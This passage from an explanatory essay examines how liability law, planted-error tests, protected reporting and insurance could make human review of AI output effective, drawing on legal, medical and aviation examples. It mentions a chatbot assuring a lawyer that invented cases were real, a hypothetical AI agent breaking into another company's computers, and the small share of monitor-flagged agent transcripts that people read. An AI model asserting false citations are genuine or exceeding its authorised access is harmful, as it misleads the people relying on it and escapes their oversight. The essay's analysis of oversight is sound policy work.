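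The best-known case is *Mata v. Avianca*, a passenger's lawsuit against an airline. Steven Schwartz used ChatGPT for legal research and got six decisions that didn't exist. When he asked the chatbot whether they were real, it answered that they were. His colleague Peter LoDuca signed the filing without reading any of them. In June 2023, the judge fined the two lawyers and their firm $5,000.

News of the case spread widely, but the problem grew. In September 2025, a California appeals court fined a lawyer $10,000 for a brief in which 21 of 23 quotations from earlier cases were invented. Damien Charlotin, a legal researcher in Paris, keeps a public database of decisions in which courts dealt with AI-invented material. He said in 2025 that new cases had risen from about two a week to two or three a day, and the database passed 1,000 decisions during 2026.

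Fines at this level should make checking worthwhile for a lawyer. Looking up 20 citations at three minutes each takes an hour. If that hour is worth $300, a $10,000 fine justifies the work whenever the chance of being caught with an invented case is above 3%, even before counting the damage to the lawyer's career. Some lawyers probably think the chance is lower. Others, like Schwartz, don't suspect that a case could be invented, so they see no risk and a larger fine can't change their behaviour.

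The count doesn't show that sanctions have failed, though, because it isn't a rate. Nobody knows how many filings lawyers now prepare with AI, or how many invented citations they remove before filing. If AI-assisted filings increased tenfold and the share with invented cases halved, the number of cases would still grow fivefold. Judges and opposing lawyers have also learned to look for invented citations, which would raise the count. Many of the people in the database represented themselves, so they had no law licence to lose and may never have heard of the lawyers who were fined.

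## How could liability rules reward review that works?

A liability rule rewards effective review if an organisation's legal costs fall when its reviewers catch more errors, but not when they only sign more forms. The malpractice studies suggest that larger damages awards alone won't achieve this. Lawmakers, doctors' groups and researchers have proposed changing who pays, what excuses them from paying, and what they must show before they use an AI.

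### Making developers and deployers pay

The simplest way to stop a firm from using a reviewer as a legal defence is to make it pay for harm whether or not it had a reviewer. In the earlier worked example, removing that defence was enough to move the reviewer from final sign-off to the input check. In October 2020, the European Parliament proposed such a rule for operators of high-risk AI, who would have had to carry insurance and pay for the harm their systems did even if they could show due diligence. The European Commission didn't take up the proposal, but British banks now refund scam victims on similar terms.

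The EU instead updated its strict liability for manufacturers. The Product Liability Directive treats software as a product, and member states have until 9 December 2026 to put it into national law. As Bauer notes, the directive lets courts presume a defect when technical complexity makes one excessively difficult to prove. A developer owes a patient just as much if a doctor missed the AI's mistake, although it can try to recover part of the money from the doctor or hospital. These rules give developers a reason to test their systems before release and monitor them afterwards.

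The doctor's role may still matter when a court decides whether the product is defective. A product is defective if it is less safe than people are entitled to expect, and courts take its instructions into account. A developer could argue that a summariser that gets one letter in 100 wrong is safe enough because its instructions tell clinicians to check every letter. The patient could reply that the developer should have foreseen that clinicians would miss some errors. If courts accept the developer's argument, sign-off will keep much of its legal value.

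The directive covers injury, damage to private property and loss of personal data, but not a wrongly refused loan or a wrongly deleted post. It also doesn't apply to a hospital that merely uses the product. The AI Liability Directive, which the Commission proposed in September 2022, would have filled part of this gap. It would have let courts order firms to disclose evidence about high-risk systems, and presume in some cases that a defendant's carelessness had caused the AI's output. A victim suing a bank or hospital could have relied on its failure to monitor the system or its use of irrelevant input data, so the proposal would have encouraged banks and hospitals to monitor their systems and check their input data.

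But according to its recitals, the proposal didn't need to cover cases where the AI only advised a person who then made the decision. The Commission reasoned that such harm is easy to trace to a human. An organisation could therefore have tried to avoid the new rules by adding a human sign-off. The Commission listed the proposal for withdrawal in February 2025, and Bauer reports that it has no successor.

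Two American proposals would move developers' liability in opposite directions. The RISE Act, which Senator Cynthia Lummis introduced in June 2025, would give developers a safe harbour when doctors, lawyers or other professionals use their AI, provided the developers publish certain information about it. The professional would remain liable, so the developer would benefit even more from having her sign off. The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft in Congress, would make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties, according to the newsletter Transformer.

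That draft mainly concerns AI that acts autonomously, such as an agent that breaks into another company's computers. People see very little of what such agents do. Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues (2026) report in *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* that AI monitors at Anthropic flag about 100,000 transcripts a week, of which people read about 50. A developer that has to pay for any harm its agents cause has a reason to find out whether those 50 are the ones that most need human review.

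Strict liability can also discourage a safer system if it applies only to AI. Suppose doctors without AI make ten harmful errors per 1,000 patients, five of them negligent, while doctors with AI make six. A hospital that must pay for every error made with AI, but only for negligent errors made without it, would pay for six errors with AI and five without, so it would save money by choosing the more dangerous option.

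### A shield for doctors

Lawmakers could also put liability on whoever is best able to prevent the harm. The American Medical Association (AMA), the largest doctors' group in the United States, argues for this in a framework it published in October 2026. The framework splits responsibility among physicians, developers and health systems (Bruce, 2026, *AMA lays out who should be liable when clinical AI harms patients*). The AMA wants accountability to fall on the party best positioned to understand a tool's risks and prevent harm (Tanner, 2026, *The liability battle over medical AI is coming*), which is close to Calabresi's cheapest cost avoider. Jesse Ehrenfeld of the AMA told TechNation that in many cases this party will be the developer, the vendor or the organisation that bought the technology.

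In November, the AMA called for federal and state laws to shield physicians who use an AI product as intended. Bettelheim (2026), in *Doctors want liability shield from AI mistakes*, reports that AI companies would also have to carry adequate liability insurance and disclose performance data. A hospital, insurer or vendor that required the use of a particular AI would be responsible for the harmful errors that resulted.

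Of these proposals, making whoever requires the AI's use liable would probably do the most to change where review happens, because a hospital can redesign a doctor's work and she usually can't. In one of the AMA's examples, an AI makes a plausible recommendation from incomplete laboratory results, and the doctor may have no way to check it. Suing her won't prevent that error, but making the hospital pay might persuade it to check the data before the AI uses them.

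Developers can currently defend themselves by arguing that the doctor made the final decision. Bettelheim describes a wrongful death case in Alabama over a tool that screened for heart abnormalities. The developer wasn't liable because its licensing agreement left final medical decisions to doctors.

The case against shielding doctors from liability is that they can prevent some errors too. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* draws on Shavell to argue that when several parties can each reduce harm, any party that isn't liable will tend to spend too little on preventing it. Suppose an AI's errors do $100 of harm per patient on average. The developer can halve that for $10 per patient, and a doctor can prevent 60% of whatever harm remains with $20 of her time. Both precautions together cost $30 and leave $20 of harm, for a total of $50, compared with $60 if only one is taken. The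 doctor has no financial reason to check if she is fully shielded, and the developer has no financial reason to improve the AI if only the doctor is liable.

A better rule for this example would make the developer pay for the remaining harm unless the doctor had skipped a reasonable check, in which case she would pay. The AMA's condition that physicians use the product "as intended" might have this effect if the intended use includes checking. But a court would then need to know whether she really checked, and it couldn't tell that from a log of signatures.

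It is hard to predict how much a liability shield would weaken care, because doctors also worry about their patients and their licences, and immunity from lawsuits had no detectable effect on outcomes in the study of births at military hospitals. The AMA, hospitals and device makers each prefer a rule that gives more of the work to somebody else. The AMA has an obvious interest in protecting its members. Bettelheim reports that hospitals want developers and vendors to monitor AI systems, while the device makers' trade group opposes monitoring rules that add burdens regardless of a product's risk.

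### A defence that depends on results

A law could limit the defence for human review to organisations that can show their review works. In the worked example, sign-off caught 10% of errors and halved the liability for the rest, while the input check caught 50% and gave no defence. Suppose the law instead halved the remaining liability only for firms that proved they caught at least 40% of errors. Sign-off would then save the firm only £50,000, less than its £200,000 cost. The input check costs the same but would save £250,000, or £375,000 if the firm proved its detection rate. The firm would therefore choose the input check, and would pay to test it if testing cost less than £125,000.

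No country seems to have enacted such a defence for AI review. Texas's Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act, in force since January 2026, has a related provision that can protect a company that discovers its own violation through testing. This encourages companies to look for problems, but it doesn't require their reviewers to catch any particular share of errors.

Several researchers have proposed measures that such a law could use. Pistillo and colleagues suggest that AI companies measure the share of deliberately planted flaws that reviewers miss. *The safety failures we are not instrumenting* proposes judging oversight by the quality of overrides, by escalations and near-miss reports, and by whether reviewers have the power to stop the system. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026), which concerns AI that writes and tests software, proposes comparing the time reviewers take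 with the time they have.

Some of these measures give stronger evidence than others. Planted errors directly measure the share of errors a reviewer catches. To assess override quality, an independent expert has to recheck a sample of both overrides and approvals, because a sample of overrides alone would leave out the AI errors that the reviewer accepted. A very short time per case can prove that the reviewer couldn't have reviewed the case, as when she takes eight seconds to approve a letter that takes two minutes to read. A long time proves little, because she may have left the screen open. An organisation can test a reviewer's authority to stop the system by planting a serious fault and seeing whether the work halts when she objects.

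*Builder, Defender, Breaker* holds that an operator who never overrides a machine known to make errors "is not reviewing, whatever the process document says". A lack of overrides shows this only in a large enough sample. If the machine is wrong once in 1,000 decisions, even a perfect reviewer has a 90% chance of finding nothing to override in her first 100. The paper also recommends that when a reviewer can't be given enough time, the organisation should limit what the machine may do by itself instead of asking her to approve its actions in a hurry.

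A reviewer's confidence is a poor substitute for these measures. In an experiment described in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026), 36 people overseeing a coding agent felt confident while missing defects that produced no visible failure. They had run generic checks instead of looking for evidence that would expose a fault. The same paper describes two AI systems whose accuracy differed by 0.3 percentage points, but people had to review 39.2% of one system's work and 29.6% of the other's to reach the same reliability. A law that made every firm review the same share of cases would therefore require too much review from some firms and too little from others.

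### How to run a planted-error test

Suppose the London practice wanted to test the summariser who checks Annie's output. Two clinicians could agree on the correct summary of a hospital letter, change one drug dose in that summary and put it in the summariser's queue without telling her. If she approved it, the software would have to stop it before it reached a patient's file. The practice would also count her false alarms.

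*Known Good, Known Bad* (2026), a protocol for testing AI judgment in science, uses similar steps. The tester establishes the answer independently, keeps a verified reference copy and introduces one known change. The tester also compares results under neutral conditions with those under an announced audit. If a summariser did much better when she knew about the test, only the result from the secret test would be a good guide to her ordinary work.

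The margin of error in the measured detection rate is roughly

2 × √(p(1 − p) / n),

where p is the share of planted errors caught and n is the number planted. If the summariser catches 16 of 20, her score is 80%, but the margin is 18 percentage points either way. This isn't enough to show that she meets a standard of 70%. If she catches 160 of 200, the margin is just under six points, and she clearly meets it.

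A reviewer who really catches 80% of errors needs a test with about 120 planted errors to have an 80% chance of showing that she catches more than 70%. If she checks 100 records a day, one of which contains a planted error, the test takes 120 working days. Ten reviewers could finish it in 12 days, but the result would be for the team as a whole and might hide one very poor reviewer.

What a test measures also depends on where the tester plants the errors. If Anthropic added errors to the 50 transcripts that people read each week, it would learn how well those readers catch them. But the readers can't catch an error that the AI monitors never flag. To find out how much the whole process catches, the company would have to plant errors in the agents' ordinary activity, before the monitors check it.

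Airports have used planted errors to test baggage screeners for decades. In a technique called *threat image projection*, software adds a picture of a gun or bomb to the X-ray image of a real bag, then shows the screener whether she caught it. Because she sees threats more often and gets immediate feedback, the test may also improve her screening.

Threat image projection tests only how well screeners read X-rays, but a checkpoint can also fail because of a poor search or badly set equipment. In 2015, ABC News reported that undercover investigators had smuggled mock explosives or banned weapons past American airport screeners in 67 of 70 attempts.

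Radiologists more often take separate tests. In Britain, staff who read breast screening mammograms use a scheme called PERFORMS, in which they interpret difficult cases with known outcomes and compare their results with their colleagues'. They know they are being tested, so the scheme measures skill better than it measures attention on an ordinary day. The experiment that hid extra cases in the routine work of 14 radiologists shows that secret testing is possible in a clinic too.

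### How firms could cheat

In the example with a 40% standard, a firm that raised its measured detection rate from 39% to 40% would cut its liability from £305,000 to £150,000, so a firm just below the standard would be tempted to cheat on the test. A discount that grew gradually with the detection rate would reduce that temptation.

The easiest way for a hospital to cheat would be to plant easy errors. The errors in Biro's faulty drafts ranged from a misspelled drug name to a missed emergency in a child. A hospital that planted only misspellings would learn little about whether its doctors catch dangerous advice. It could also cheat by warning its reviewers, reducing their workload during the test or putting its best people on duty.

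A firm could also repeat a small test until it got a good result. A reviewer who really catches 60% of errors has about a 5% chance of catching at least 16 out of 20 in a test. If the firm ran ten such tests and reported only the best, it would have about a 41% chance of reporting a score of 80% or more.

To make cheating harder, an outside body could choose the errors from real incidents and plant them at random times, and the firm could be required to report every test. Tests that an organisation runs on itself may overstate its performance. In 2016, the US Government Accountability Office reported that airport screeners had performed worse in covert tests by an outside contractor than in tests by the screening agency's own staff.

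Even if the test is honest, excusing a hospital from liability because its reviewers did well may be unfair to patients. If the reviewers catch 80% of errors, patients harmed by the other 20% may get nothing. Strict liability would compensate them and still give the hospital a reason to improve its review, without a court having to assess any test. But strict liability does nothing about errors that never come to light, whereas testing reviewers with planted errors can measure how many of those they would catch. A legislature could combine strict liability with testing by making the hospital compensate every known victim but reducing its regulatory fines if its review tested well.

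### Protecting people who report mistakes

Reviewers who fear punishment have a reason to hide the errors they missed. Aviation deals with this by protecting people who report mistakes. Since 1976, NASA has collected confidential reports of errors and near misses from pilots, air traffic controllers and others. The Federal Aviation Administration, which can fine pilots or suspend their licences, generally can't use these reports against them unless they concern a crime or an accident. Under some conditions, a pilot who unintentionally broke a rule and reported it within ten days can also avoid a penalty even if the regulator learns of the violation another way.

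American hospitals have a partial equivalent. Under the Patient Safety and Quality Improvement Act of 2005, they can send confidential reports to registered patient safety organisations, and patients generally can't use those reports in lawsuits. If the London practice had such protection, the summariser could explain that she had corrected Annie's text and then saved the wrong version. The practice might then change the software so that it couldn't file the original once she had begun correcting it.

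Protected reporting wouldn't directly change where review happens, but it would show managers where errors enter and at which step people tend to notice them. People can report only the errors they notice, though, and most participants in the heart-sound experiment didn't notice that the AI was failing. Voluntary reports also can't provide a detection rate, because the number of reports may rise when people make more mistakes or when they become more willing to admit them.

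Confidentiality also harms patients if it keeps them from learning what went wrong. The law can limit this harm by protecting only the report, so a court can still see the medical record and the AI's logs.

### Insurance and promises to pay

An insurer can influence review by charging less to firms that take useful precautions or by refusing to cover firms that don't. Many cyber insurers, for example, ask whether a company's staff need a second proof of identity to log in. Bauer (2026), in *Insuring the Fallback*, reports that some general liability policies began to exclude generative AI in January 2026, while other insurers had begun to sell dedicated AI cover with eight-figure limits. A firm that loses its cover has more of its own money at risk, so it may check more carefully, but a firm that couldn't pay a large claim anyway may not.

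Bauer's paper models how a firm could use a contract to prove the quality of its review. Clients can no longer judge a radiology group by its reports, because an AI writes fluent ones whether or not anyone checks them. But the group could promise to pay a fixed sum whenever an AI error gets through. This promise costs the group less if its staff are still good at catching errors.

For example, suppose the AI is wrong in 2% of cases and clients can prove half of the errors that get through. Two groups each promise $10,000 per proven error. The careful group catches 80% of errors, so it expects to pay $20 per case. The careless group catches 20% and expects to pay $80. If clients will pay an extra $50 for a report with this promise, only the careful group can profit from offering it.

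Insurance can spoil this signal. Suppose an insurer covers 90% of the cost without checking either group's work and charges both the same $45 premium, based on their average cost. With the 10% they still pay themselves, the promise now costs the careful group $47 per case and the careless group $53, so both could profit from making it if clients paid an extra $55. If the insurer audited the groups and priced each correctly, the costs would return to $20 and $80.

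Bauer generalises this in a formula. The money behind a promise that helps clients tell careful firms from careless ones is at most

W + (1 + λ)qK,

where W is the firm's own capital, K is the amount the insurer can pay, λ is the insurer's mark-up and q is the chance that its audit reveals how good the firm is. With $1 million of capital, $10 million of insurance and no mark-up, the total is $1 million if the insurer never looks and $4 million if its audit works 30% of the time. More insurance without an audit adds nothing.

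Bauer imagines an insurer that audits training logs, drills and staff rosters. Logs and rosters show whether a firm followed procedure, so an insurer would learn more from planting errors and checking whether reviewers catch them. His results are mathematical, and he hasn't tested them on real firms. His compliance consultancy could gain if firms had to certify their human review.

Courts may also refuse to enforce a promise to pay a large sum. If clients can prove only half the failures, the payment must be twice their loss for them to break even on average. English courts won't enforce a penalty that is out of all proportion to the client's legitimate interest in the contract. In his paper on the AI Act, Bauer considers whether keeping skilled human reviewers could count as such an interest, but he knows of no court that has accepted this.

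Contracts in American medicine often leave liability with the clinician instead of the AI vendor. A clinician writing for KevinMD (2026) describes terms of service that do this and disclaim any role for the vendor in diagnosis or treatment. NSO's *Liability and Risk Management for Using AI Tools* advises buyers to negotiate for *indemnification*, where the vendor covers certain losses, and for information that helps them monitor the AI. But vendors may resist broad promises of this kind, according to ArentFox Schiff's *AI Service Agreements in Health Care*.

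Some companies may accept more of the risk as their AI becomes more independent. Tanner reports that Doctronic, which is testing AI-assisted prescription renewals in Utah, has bought malpractice insurance, and that the state is considering shared liability. An insurer that covers the AI company has a reason to ask how often the AI is wrong, whereas one that covers just the doctor may ask only whether she signs the prescription.

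### Justifying the algorithm first

Ben Green proposes that, before anyone suffers harm, government agencies justify an algorithm and their plans for overseeing it. While gathering evidence for this, an agency might find that reviewers catch errors best at an earlier step, or that it shouldn't use the algorithm. The AMA similarly says that AI agents in medicine must earn clinical authority through evidence (Bruce, 2026, *AMA*).

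Canada's existing rules are less demanding. Federal departments must assess the likely impact of an automated decision system before using it, and they must publish the results. For the systems with the greatest impact, a person must make the final decision, but the rules don't require departments to measure how many errors that person catches.

The Swedish breast screening trial is an example of better evidence, because researchers compared the new arrangement with the old one before many regions adopted it. But such a trial takes years, and the AI may have changed by the time it ends. A small agency might also hire a consultant to write a long justification that nobody reads. Planted-error tests would be cheaper than a full trial, and the agency could repeat them whenever the software changed.

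### The designs compared

| Design | What triggers liability | Where review would move | Evidence | Main risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict liability for developers or deployers | Harm from a defect or error, even if the firm took care | To the checks that prevent the most harm for their cost, often before release | Scam refunds in Britain offer a partial parallel | Hidden errors go unpunished, and firms may avoid safer AI |
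| Liability for the party best able to prevent harm, with a shield for doctors | Harm that this party could have prevented | From the doctor to the developer and hospital | Economic theory and indirect evidence from military hospitals | Doctors check less carefully |
| Defence based on measured detection | Harm, unless tests show that the review works | To the checkpoint with the best test results | Airports and clinics have run such tests, but not as a legal defence | Firms rig the tests, and some victims get nothing |
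| Protected error reporting | As before, but reports can't be used to punish the reporter | Towards steps where reports reveal errors | Long use in aviation, without a measured detection rate | Errors that nobody notices stay hidden |
| Insurance and contractual pledges | A proven error that the policy or contract covers | To whatever the insurer audits | Bauer's untested model and the history of anaesthesia | Insurers reward paperwork |
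| Justification before use | Using an algorithm without the required evidence | To whichever step the evidence supports, or nowhere if the agency drops the algorithm | The Swedish trial shows that such evidence is obtainable | Delay, or a justification that is only a formality |
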